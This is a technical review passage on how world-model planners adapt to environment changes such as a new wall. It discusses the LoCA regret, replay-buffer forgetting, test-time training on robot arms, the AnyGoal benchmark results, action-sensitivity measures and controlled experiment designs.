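After hitting a wall, an agent should change the route it takes from its starting point, not just its next move. *Local change adaptation* (LoCA) tests for this kind of response. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) based the test on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals.

The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, which at first give rewards of 4 and 2. The agent trains until its estimates settle, and mostly learns to head for T1. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, and the agent trains only inside a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave. Finally, it trains in the whole environment, with regular tests of whether it now heads for T2. If $f_i$ is the share of episodes in test $i$ that reach T2 in time, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests, then

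$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta.$$

An agent that fails every test for 2,000 steps and then passes them all has a regret of 2,000. An ideal planner has a regret of 0, because once it learns inside the zone that T1 is now worth less, it can work out the consequences everywhere else.

In a small grid world, a planner that stored its model as a table had a regret of 0, while Sarsa, which learns without a model, had a regret of 14,920. Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a deep planning system with record results on Atari games. They used Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. MuZero's lowest regret was 2,240, against Sarsa's 7,300. It therefore adapted faster than a method with no model, but it still needed retraining, which an ideal planner would not.

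In another of their experiments, they gave a grid-world agent models that predicted one, two or five steps ahead from the current state and the first action. The regrets were 1,680, 24,870 and 34,770, respectively. The longer predictions depended on what the agent usually did after the first action, so they still reflected its old habit of heading for T1. A state-only model, used to plan without actions, also averages over the data collector's actions, so it could have the same problem after a change. This experiment did not test a state-only model.

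In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues replaced the regret with a yes-or-no test. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best possible return across the whole environment while training only in the zone around T1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images, on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted.

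The cause was that both agents train on a store of past experience, and either keeping or clearing it led to errors. When Wan and colleagues left the store alone, outdated examples kept DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 too high. When they cleared it at the change, the prediction at T1 became correct, but the network forgot the rewards everywhere else. A network that has to learn about a new wall would have the same problem. If the 530 old crossings stay in its training data, they show the point moving through the place where the wall now stands, but if all the old data is discarded, the network may forget how the point moves on the rest of the map.

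Later work has largely solved this problem for changes in reward. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) delete the oldest examples only from the neighbourhood of each new one. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a deep version of Dyna-Q all came close to the best possible return. In a grid world, the method stored about 25,600 examples. The best ordinary replay buffer held 1.8 million, and the agent using it still got worse over time.

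A new wall could make this method's neighbourhoods outdated, because the agent learns early in training which states are neighbours and then keeps that definition fixed. On the 2 by 2 map, (−0.02, 0) and (0.02, 0) are one step apart before the wall appears and 21 steps apart afterwards. Data from collisions on the left could therefore displace data from the right that are still correct. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that the neighbourhoods would need updating if the dynamics changed.

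Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead divide the environment among several models and update only the one whose region has changed. They report that this lets deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer adapt. They also introduce a harder test in which the zone around T1 becomes slippery, so the dynamics change as well as the reward. But their agent detects changes by noticing unfamiliar rewards. If the reward is the negative distance to the goal, a point stuck at a new wall receives only familiar rewards, so this method would miss the wall. Comparing predicted and actual positions would detect it.

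None of these LoCA tests blocked a route. The grid-world experiments in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* come closer because they include barrier changes, though these need not involve a wall. WorldCloner, an agent whose world model consists of learned rules, adapted more efficiently to every type of change than a neural policy with no world model. DreamerV2 had trouble in one case because its model kept predicting harm from lava after the change. DreamerV2 trains its policy entirely on imagined experience, with hundreds of policy updates for each update of the world model, so an outdated prediction can distort many policy updates before new data correct it.

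### Test-time training on robots

A robot can also practise in a new setting and retrain its world model before it attempts the task. In *World Action Planner*, Xiangcheng Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) did this with a real arm that had to put a can into a basket. A vision-language model proposes where to move the gripper, and the world model generates a video of the result. The vision-language model then checks the video for collisions and adjusts the plan.

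The vision-language model first controlled the arm without the world model. All ten attempts failed because the can hit the rim of the basket or fell outside it. The world model, which had learned from simulated tasks, was then trained on these ten failures for 100 steps. Its videos showed the can hitting the rim, even for a purple can that did not appear in the ten attempts, so the planner lifted the can higher.

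The full system succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with the original green can and 12 of 20 with the purple one. The same vision-language model without a world model succeeded in 2 of 20 with each, although its instructions included a warning to leave enough clearance. These gaps are too large to be chance. But the full system adds the world model, the search and the 100 training steps together, so the comparison can't show how much the training contributed. Measuring that would require running the system with the same world model before its update.

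*WorldAgen* (Chi Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does include that baseline. Its network has one part that predicts actions and another that predicts future images. In a new environment, the robot first explores at random. The system then uses the recorded results to update the layers that both parts share, while keeping the action part frozen. The tests used two simulated manipulation benchmarks, CALVIN and LIBERO. CALVIN counts how many of five tasks the robot completes in a row, and LIBERO gives a success rate.

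| Test | No world model | World model, no update | World model, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Action Planner, green can | 10% | Not given | 70% |
| World Action Planner, purple can | 10% | Not given | 60% |
| WorldAgen, CALVIN | 2.96 tasks | 3.87 tasks | 3.93 tasks |
| WorldAgen, LIBERO | 46.5% | 75.5% | 79.0% |

For WorldAgen, learning to predict images made a much larger difference than updating those predictions at test time. The 3.5-point gain from updating on LIBERO is uncertain. Six of the ten tasks did not change, one got worse, and a single task, putting a mug in a microwave, rose from 35% to 60%. All the scores are multiples of five, which suggests 20 trials per task. If so, the gain is seven more successes in 200 trials, well within the range of chance. Another table in *WorldAgen* gives 78.0% for what appears to be the same model without updates, which would reduce the gain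 to one point.

On CALVIN, the score rose from 3.871 with the smallest amount of test-time exploration data to 3.928 with 34 times as much, then fell to 3.917 with even more. Chi Wan and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to overfit to generating images.

Neither system had to get around an added obstacle. The closest case is the basket's rim, which the world model learned about from collisions, but the basket was part of the task from the beginning. WorldAgen doesn't search for a route. It chooses its actions before it predicts their results, so a better world model can improve those choices only through the layers that action selection and prediction share.

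### What does a score after adaptation measure?

A high score after adaptation shows that the agent learned what it needed from the new data, but not how well it could handle the obstacle beforehand. Suppose two planners face a visible wall. One gets around it in 60% of first attempts and the other in none, but after ten collisions both succeed 90% of the time. If a tester reports only the 90%, the planners look equally good, even though only one had a model that could predict the wall's effect before any collisions.

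Wan and colleagues make a similar objection to the LoCA regret. Once an agent can collect data from the whole environment, most learning methods eventually adapt, with or without a world model. Better exploration or a better representation of the input can also shorten retraining, so a lower regret may not be due to planning.

The LoCA regret also doesn't measure how much training a planner needs to learn about a change. The planner that scored 0 in the grid world still scored 0 when it learned its model ten times more slowly, because the regret is counted only after the training around T1 has finished. If the change were a wall, a robot's training would consist of collisions, and ten times as many could break the robot.

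Poor transfer can also be mistaken for slow adaptation. *Mars* (2024) tested DreamerV3, which had been trained in the survival game Crafter, in a version with altered terrain, and its average reward fell from 11.5 to 5.3. *Mars* describes this as a failure to adapt quickly. But if the agent did no further training on the new terrain, the drop measures only how well its old knowledge transferred.

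A tester can separate the two by freezing the model for the first attempt and then reporting success as a function of the number of collisions. The first-attempt score tests what the model learned in training if the wall is visible, as in the FourRooms tests, but if the wall is hidden, it depends on whether the planner happened to choose a route around it.

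## What can these tests show about generalisation?

An agent that reaches a goal behind a new wall has found a way round that wall from one starting position. A success rate alone can't support the broader claims that the model predicted contact correctly, that it learned a reusable rule about blocking, or that the system will cope with other obstacles.

### What evidence does each claim need?

The recorded path shows whether the agent took a detour, but not whether the planner accounted for the wall or chose the detour by chance.

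A good detour is also little evidence that the model predicts contact correctly, because the agent never touches the wall. To check those predictions, the tester has to query the model at points beside the wall, with actions that the planner would reject. In the running example, a point at (−0.02, 0) should stay where it is if it tries to step right and move normally if it steps up. Both queries are needed, because a model that predicted no movement for any action near a wall would still be correct about the step to the right.

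Testing the claim about a reusable rule requires running the same pairs of queries at walls whose positions and lengths were absent from training, and again in the same scenes with the wall removed. Removing the wall should change the prediction for the blocked step but not for the free one.

To support a claim about untested obstacles, the tester has to specify a population of obstacles and draw a random sample from it. If a system gets round all of 20 randomly drawn walls, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 60 walls and no failures, the limit falls to 5%. Neither figure applies to curved walls if every wall in the sample was straight. A planner with an accurate obstacle map might also pass this test without its model predicting any contact.

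### Familiar parts and new kinds of obstacle

Nam and colleagues use marginal and joint support, defined earlier, to state how new a test is. Let $\mathcal{Z}_k$ be the marginal support of factor $k$ of the state, and $\mathcal{A}$ that of the actions. Together they allow every combination in

$$\mathcal{C}^{\times} = \mathcal{Z}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{Z}_K \times \mathcal{A}.$$

The joint support $\mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}$ contains only the combinations that actually occurred. A test of recombination uses cases inside $\mathcal{C}^{\times}$ but outside $\mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}$.

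Suppose a wall can stand in four places and have its door at four heights. Four training layouts could show every place and every height once, leaving the other 12 of the 16 layouts as unseen combinations of familiar parts. A curtain that slows the point instead of stopping it is a new kind of obstacle, because it lies outside the marginal support (the values each feature takes in training).

This description applies only if the model's input includes the wall, so that the wall's position and the door's height are part of the state.

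A model can handle familiar parts if it has learned local rules, such as the FourRooms rule that a forward step fails when there is no free cell ahead. Nam and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each factor's next value depends on only a few inputs, training has covered those inputs, and the learned rule for factor $k$ is wrong by at most $\epsilon_k$ on them. The error on a new combination is then at most

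$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \epsilon_K^2}.$$

If the rules for the point's two coordinates are accurate to 0.003 and 0.004 units, the predicted position is within 0.005 units of the true one, even in a layout absent from training. The proof assumes that training finds the right local rules and that the model can select the one that applies, for example the rule for free motion or for contact. Nam and colleagues stress that recordings of an expert may not be enough to meet either assumption.

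The curtain produces a local input that was absent from training. The training data are equally consistent with the curtain stopping the point and with the curtain slowing it, so a correct prediction would depend on the model's built-in assumptions or on luck. We therefore learn less about a model from its failure with a curtain than from its failure with a familiar wall in an unseen place.

An image can be unfamiliar to a model even when each of its parts appeared in training. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes how an encoder and decoder may reconstruct an unseen maze with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from training. The dynamics model then predicts movement through the wrong maze, however good its local rules are.

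### What did AnyGoal find?

Nam and colleagues built the AnyGoal benchmark to test recombination. They trained models on four base tasks, using recordings of experts, and tested them on eight variants with different goals:

- TwoRoom has one variant, TR-Route, in which the agent follows a triangular route instead of heading through the opening between the rooms.
- Push-T has three variants. In Avoid-T, the agent goes to a corner without touching the T-shaped block. In Stack-T, it turns the block the opposite way, so that block and target form a plus sign. In Anti-goal, it pushes the block away from the target.
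- In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg, it moves around the box that holds the slot without touching the peg. In Extract-Peg, it pulls the peg out and carries it elsewhere.
- Cube has two variants. In Cube-Hop, the gripper moves around without intentionally moving the cube. In Cube-Diagonal, it grips the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces.

Nam and colleagues used three checks to test whether each factor in a variant, taken alone, stayed within the values covered in training (its marginal support). The first compared the factor's range with its range in training. The second measured each value's distance from the training average, relative to the spread of the training data. The third estimated the density of the training data around each value. For the distance and density checks, they set the threshold so that 99% of the training data passed, and they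 required at least 95% of the variant's data to pass. Every factor met the criteria, though some did so narrowly, with about 95.4% of the data passing. They also estimated density over action, agent state and object state together, to measure how rare the variant's combinations were in training.

These checks treat each factor separately, so they can't guarantee that the contact is familiar. Nam and colleagues describe the grip in Cube-Diagonal as a new type of contact, which makes that variant closer to a new kind of obstacle than to a new arrangement of familiar ones.

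Five of the models received images: LeWM, DINO-WM, SMWM, DriftWorld and IRASim. SMWM trains its encoder so that the action can be recovered from successive latent states, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate future images. Three further models received the true state instead, and their predictors were modelled on those of LeWM, DINO-WM and DriftWorld.

All eight used the same CEM search, with 300 candidates in each of 30 iterations. The goal was a state recorded 25 steps after the start. The agent executed each 25-step plan in full and had 50 steps in total, so it made at most two plans. It therefore had little chance to use feedback to correct for a bad prediction. This suits a test of the model, but it may understate how well the same model would do if the agent replanned after every step.

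The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state, LeWM type | True state, DINO-WM type | True state, DriftWorld type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (base) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| TR-Route (free space) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T (base) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 | 92 | 89 |
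| Avoid-T (free space) | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 | 67 | 54 |
| Anti-goal (contact) | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 | 81 | 76 |
| Insert-Peg (base) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 | 71 | 71 |
| Avoid-Peg (free space) | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 | 89 | 81 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 | 25 | 19 |
| Cube (base) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 | 21 | 25 |
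| Cube-Hop (free space) | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 | 58 | 79 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 | 11 | 19 |

With true states, success held steady or rose in all 12 comparisons between a base task and a free-space variant, and fell in all 12 comparisons between a base task and a contact variant. So poor encoders can't be the only reason for the failures. Walls also affect motion through contact, so a model that predicts free motion well may still be wrong when an obstacle is in the way.

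The gains in free space are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look, because those variants are probably easier. An episode of Cube succeeds only if both the gripper and the cube end up in the right place. In Cube-Hop, the cube starts in the right place, so the gripper only has to reach its own target without moving the cube.

The prediction errors mostly agree with the success rates, but the ratios between them can mislead. Over five steps, the LeWM-type model with true states had 940 times as much error on Cube-Diagonal as on Cube, while the DriftWorld-type model had 0.58 times as much. The first ratio is so large partly because the LeWM-type model's error on Cube was only 0.000056. On Cube-Diagonal, the two models' errors were about 0.053 and 0.030, which are fairly close if both models use the same scale.

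The TwoRoom tests show that planning can get worse even when prediction improves. Over 25 steps, all eight models predicted TR-Route more accurately than TwoRoom, although over five steps the errors of LeWM and the DINO-WM-type model with true states rose slightly. Yet success fell for three of the five models that received images, while SMWM and DINO-WM stayed at 100%. The images in TR-Route should be familiar, since only the agent's position changes and it stays within the training range. Nam and colleagues suggest that a learned latent space may distort the distances that the planner relies on. This could explain LeWM's drop from 89% to 81%, but not DriftWorld's larger one, because DriftWorld has no encoder and its planner compares pixels. DriftWorld's error over 25 steps fell by about 99% while its success fell by 17 points, so the pixel comparison or the search may have caused the drop.

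Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/150, which suggests 50 episodes for each of three seeds. If so, LeWM's drop on TR-Route is only just larger than chance would explain. On three of the four base tasks, Nam and colleagues used the official trained versions of LeWM and DINO-WM, so the seeds varied only the evaluation on those tasks. Retraining the models might change the results.

### Do the models use the action they receive?

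A planner can compare actions only if the model's predictions depend on them. But a model can fit narrow data while ignoring its action input, and it then predicts the expert's next move whatever action the planner is considering.

Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut in LeWM with the swapped-action test described earlier. For a training state $s$ with recorded action $a$, and a fixed set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{cf}}$ of substitute actions, the action sensitivity is

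$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_{\text{cf}}|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{cf}}} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \rVert_2,$$

where $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of its prediction. Each set had nine actions, spread as evenly as possible while staying within the training range. The model's low sensitivity where the expert had little choice suggests that it partly predicts what the expert would have done.

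The Avoid-T results suggest that biased training data limits generalisation, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Push-T, an expert far from the block moves towards it, and LeWM's success fell from 85% to 27% when the agent had to stay away from the block. Models given the true states learned from the same task but succeeded in 99% or 100% of Avoid-T episodes, so LeWM's encoder probably contributes to its failures.

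Nam and colleagues caution that low sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean wrong predictions. For example, suppose each of the nine actions combines a horizontal step of −0.035, 0 or 0.035 with a vertical step of one of the same sizes, and the recorded action is a step straight to the right. In open space, a perfect model that outputs positions has a sensitivity of 0.048. At (−0.02, 0), just left of a wall, the three actions with a rightward part don't move the point, so the perfect model's sensitivity falls to 0.023. A model that ignores the wall stays at 0.048, so here the less sensitive model is the correct one. The walls around the opening in TwoRoom might lower a correct model's sensitivity in the same way.

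A better measure would check whether the action makes the prediction more accurate. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, define one:

$$\hat{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \hat{p}_\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) - D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \hat{p}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \Big].$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution over next states, $\hat{p}$ is the model's prediction, and $\hat{p}_\pi$ is that prediction averaged over the actions of a policy $\pi$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ grows as a prediction gets further from the truth. A model that ignores the action scores zero, and one that responds to it wrongly can score below zero. In a grid world, this score had a correlation of 0.979 with the accuracy of the simulated transitions. Some of that correlation is expected by construction,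 because both quantities measure accurate prediction.

Bateman and colleagues also prove that no model can score higher than the information the actions carry about the next state. If 90% of steps go right and 10% go up, that limit is 0.33 nats in open space (a nat is a unit of information), compared with 1.39 nats for four equally common directions. The limit applies only to the actions used in the test. A model trained on narrow data could still predict the effects of other actions correctly if its built-in assumptions were right, but little in the narrow data would train it to do so.

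More varied data can improve a model's predictions more than a larger amount of the same data. On Push-T, Bateman and colleagues trained on 3,000 expert episodes plus 500 collected to reveal the effects of actions. They scored how well the predicted images placed both the agent and the block, but did not measure planning in these comparisons. When a weak policy supplied the test actions, adding the 500 episodes raised the score from 0.203 to 0.344, while training on 300,000 expert episodes gave 0.224. When the test policy pushed the block away from its target, the 300,000 expert episodes gave the better score, 0.198 against 0.165 for the smaller mixed set.

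Two other checks take less work because they need only recorded data or the model itself. Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among examples and see whether the prediction error changes. If the error hardly changes, the model is not using the actions. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) also tests whether predictions change in the right direction, by varying a car's steering while holding the model's random noise fixed. Steering and the predicted shift of the scene had a rank correlation of 0.81 for the diffusion model and −0.18 for a regression model. The diffusion model's shift was large enough to detect in 18 of 40 scenes, and was in the right direction in all 18. An equivalent test for a wall would vary the direction of a step and check that the predicted movement stops only for directions that hit the wall.

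### Which other explanations should a tester rule out?

Even a model that uses its actions may not be the reason for a good score, or for a bad one. Each rival explanation has a control that changes one part of the system and keeps the rest:

| Score | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The tester supplied the obstacle as a cost | Use the same cost with a model of the empty map |
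| Good | Feedback corrected a poor plan | Execute the whole plan before replanning, with the model's weights fixed |
| Good | One of many varied plans happened to miss the obstacle | Give the empty-map model the same noise and number of candidates |
| Good | The obstacle was easy to avoid | Count how often a planner with the empty-map model succeeds, then lengthen the wall |
| Bad | The encoder lost or misplaced the obstacle | Decode the first image before any prediction, then supply true states |
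| Bad | The dynamics model predicted the wrong movement | Replace it with the simulator |
| Bad | The search never proposed a detour | Add a known detour to the candidates |
| Bad | The cost rejected the detour | Score the same plans by shortest-path distance |

The empty-map model appears three times because it shows how much the system achieves with no learned knowledge of the obstacle. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, similarly counts a prediction as useful only if it improves behaviour over a matched alternative that doesn't use it. If a learned model succeeds in 80% of episodes and the empty-map model in 75%, what the learned model has learned about the wall accounts for at most a small part of the 80%.

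A tester can quickly narrow down the cause of a failure by adding a known detour to the planner's candidate plans. If the planner picks the detour and succeeds, the search was at fault. If it rejects the detour, the tester can run all the candidates in the simulator and score their true outcomes with the same cost function. If a plan that gets stuck still scores better than the detour, the cost function is at fault.

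Liu and colleagues' nearby targets were a control of this kind. Two iterations of CEM with a nearby target beat 30 iterations with the final goal on all four tasks, so more searching wasn't a substitute for a better target. The paths on Push-T also support this, since 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal ended with the agent or block barely moving, while all 89 successes with nearby targets included a stretch that led away from the goal.

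Replacing one part can change others, though. On Cube, SMWM succeeded in 73% of episodes, while the LeWM-type model, which has the same kind of predictor but receives true states, succeeded in 30%. True states can hardly contain less information, but using them also changes the planner's cost function, which becomes a distance over 15 numbers with no extra weight on those that decide success. A gain after replacing a part is therefore informative, but the lack of a gain doesn't rule out a fault in that part.

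If the dynamics model causes the failure, the tester still needs to know whether it learned badly or had too little relevant data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* separates these causes with a bound on regret that grows with the product of the model's error and a measure of how poorly the data cover the planner's actions. This measure uses the ratio of how often the planner takes each action to how often the data collector took it. The ratio is 10 for an action that the planner always takes but that makes up 10% of the data, and infinite for one that the planner takes but that never occurs in the data. More rollouts per action reduce random noise in the scores but can't supply the missing data.

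The same work uses estimates of these quantities to choose which decisions to trust. In a simulated arm task with contact, average regret was 0.07 for trusted decisions and 0.38 for the rest. But all the estimates come from recorded data, so they would not change if a hidden wall appeared after training, and the method could still label a plan that runs into the wall as trusted.

### A test that would isolate the effect of leaving out actions

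None of these controls shows whether planning without actions helps. The two planners in the 2019 test differed in their models, and perhaps in their noise and obstacle information. A better test would change one factor at a time.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, works out what to expect in theory. For actions that occur in the data, the earlier formula for inverse dynamics can be turned round to give

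$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{p(s' \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,s')}{p(a \mid s)}.$$

The right-hand side contains a state-only model, an inverse dynamics model and the data collector's policy. If all three are exact, together they contain the same information about recorded actions as an action-conditioned model. Planners built on either side from equal data should therefore have the same information available, and any difference in performance must come from imperfect learning or from how the planners use the learned models.

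Yu also shows that a system merely reproduces the data collector's policy if it samples a future from the data's distribution and then an action from the inverse model. This result doesn't cover planners that choose futures using a cost function.

Three planners would be enough to separate the effects:

- The *state planner* searches over states. Its energy-based model scores $(s, s')$, and a learned inverse dynamics model supplies the actions.
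- The *action planner* searches over actions. Its energy-based model scores $(s, a, s')$ and takes the next state with the lowest energy as its prediction.
- The *mixed planner* searches over states but scores them with the action planner's model, using the action that the inverse dynamics model returns for each transition.

The state planner and the mixed planner differ only in whether the model receives the action. The mixed planner and the action planner use the same model but search over different things. Only the state and mixed planners need inverse dynamics, so the tester should also run them with the true inverse dynamics function to measure how much using a learned one reduces their performance.

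Everything else should be the same, including the models' training data, network size and number of tuning runs. All three planners should use MPPI with the same goal cost and weight on the energy. The search budget should count network evaluations as well as candidates, because the action planner may need many evaluations per step to find the next state with the lowest energy. The tester can match the noise on the empty map by adjusting it until each planner proposes equally many paths that stray at least 0.5 units from the straight line. Each planner should run once with replanning after every step and once with 25-step plans.

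Training each planner on two datasets of equal size would test whether the data collector's habits affect its performance. Both datasets should include collisions with walls, but one would have random moves in every direction and the other mostly moves to the right. If the state planner does well with the random data and badly with the biased data, its energy probably penalises moves that are rare in training. A similar drop for the action planner would suggest that its model had not learned what those moves do.

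The layouts should include both familiar walls in new combinations and new kinds of obstacle, scored separately. If the difference in success rate between two planners varies across layouts with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, estimating the average difference to within 5 points takes about 140 layouts. The tester should also retrain every model with several random seeds.

Finally, each planner should face the walls under three conditions: visible in the input, supplied to every planner as the same penalty, and hidden. With a visible wall, the test covers both the model and the search. With a penalty, it mainly compares the searches. A hidden wall doesn't test what the planners know, because neither can learn of it from the recorded data. Yu constructs a similar case with two actions, in which no amount of observation guarantees the right choice but one informative trial can.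 The planners should therefore tie on their first plan past a hidden wall. If one does better, the tester has probably failed to match the noise or some other part of the search, and a lead of the same size in the other two conditions would mean little.
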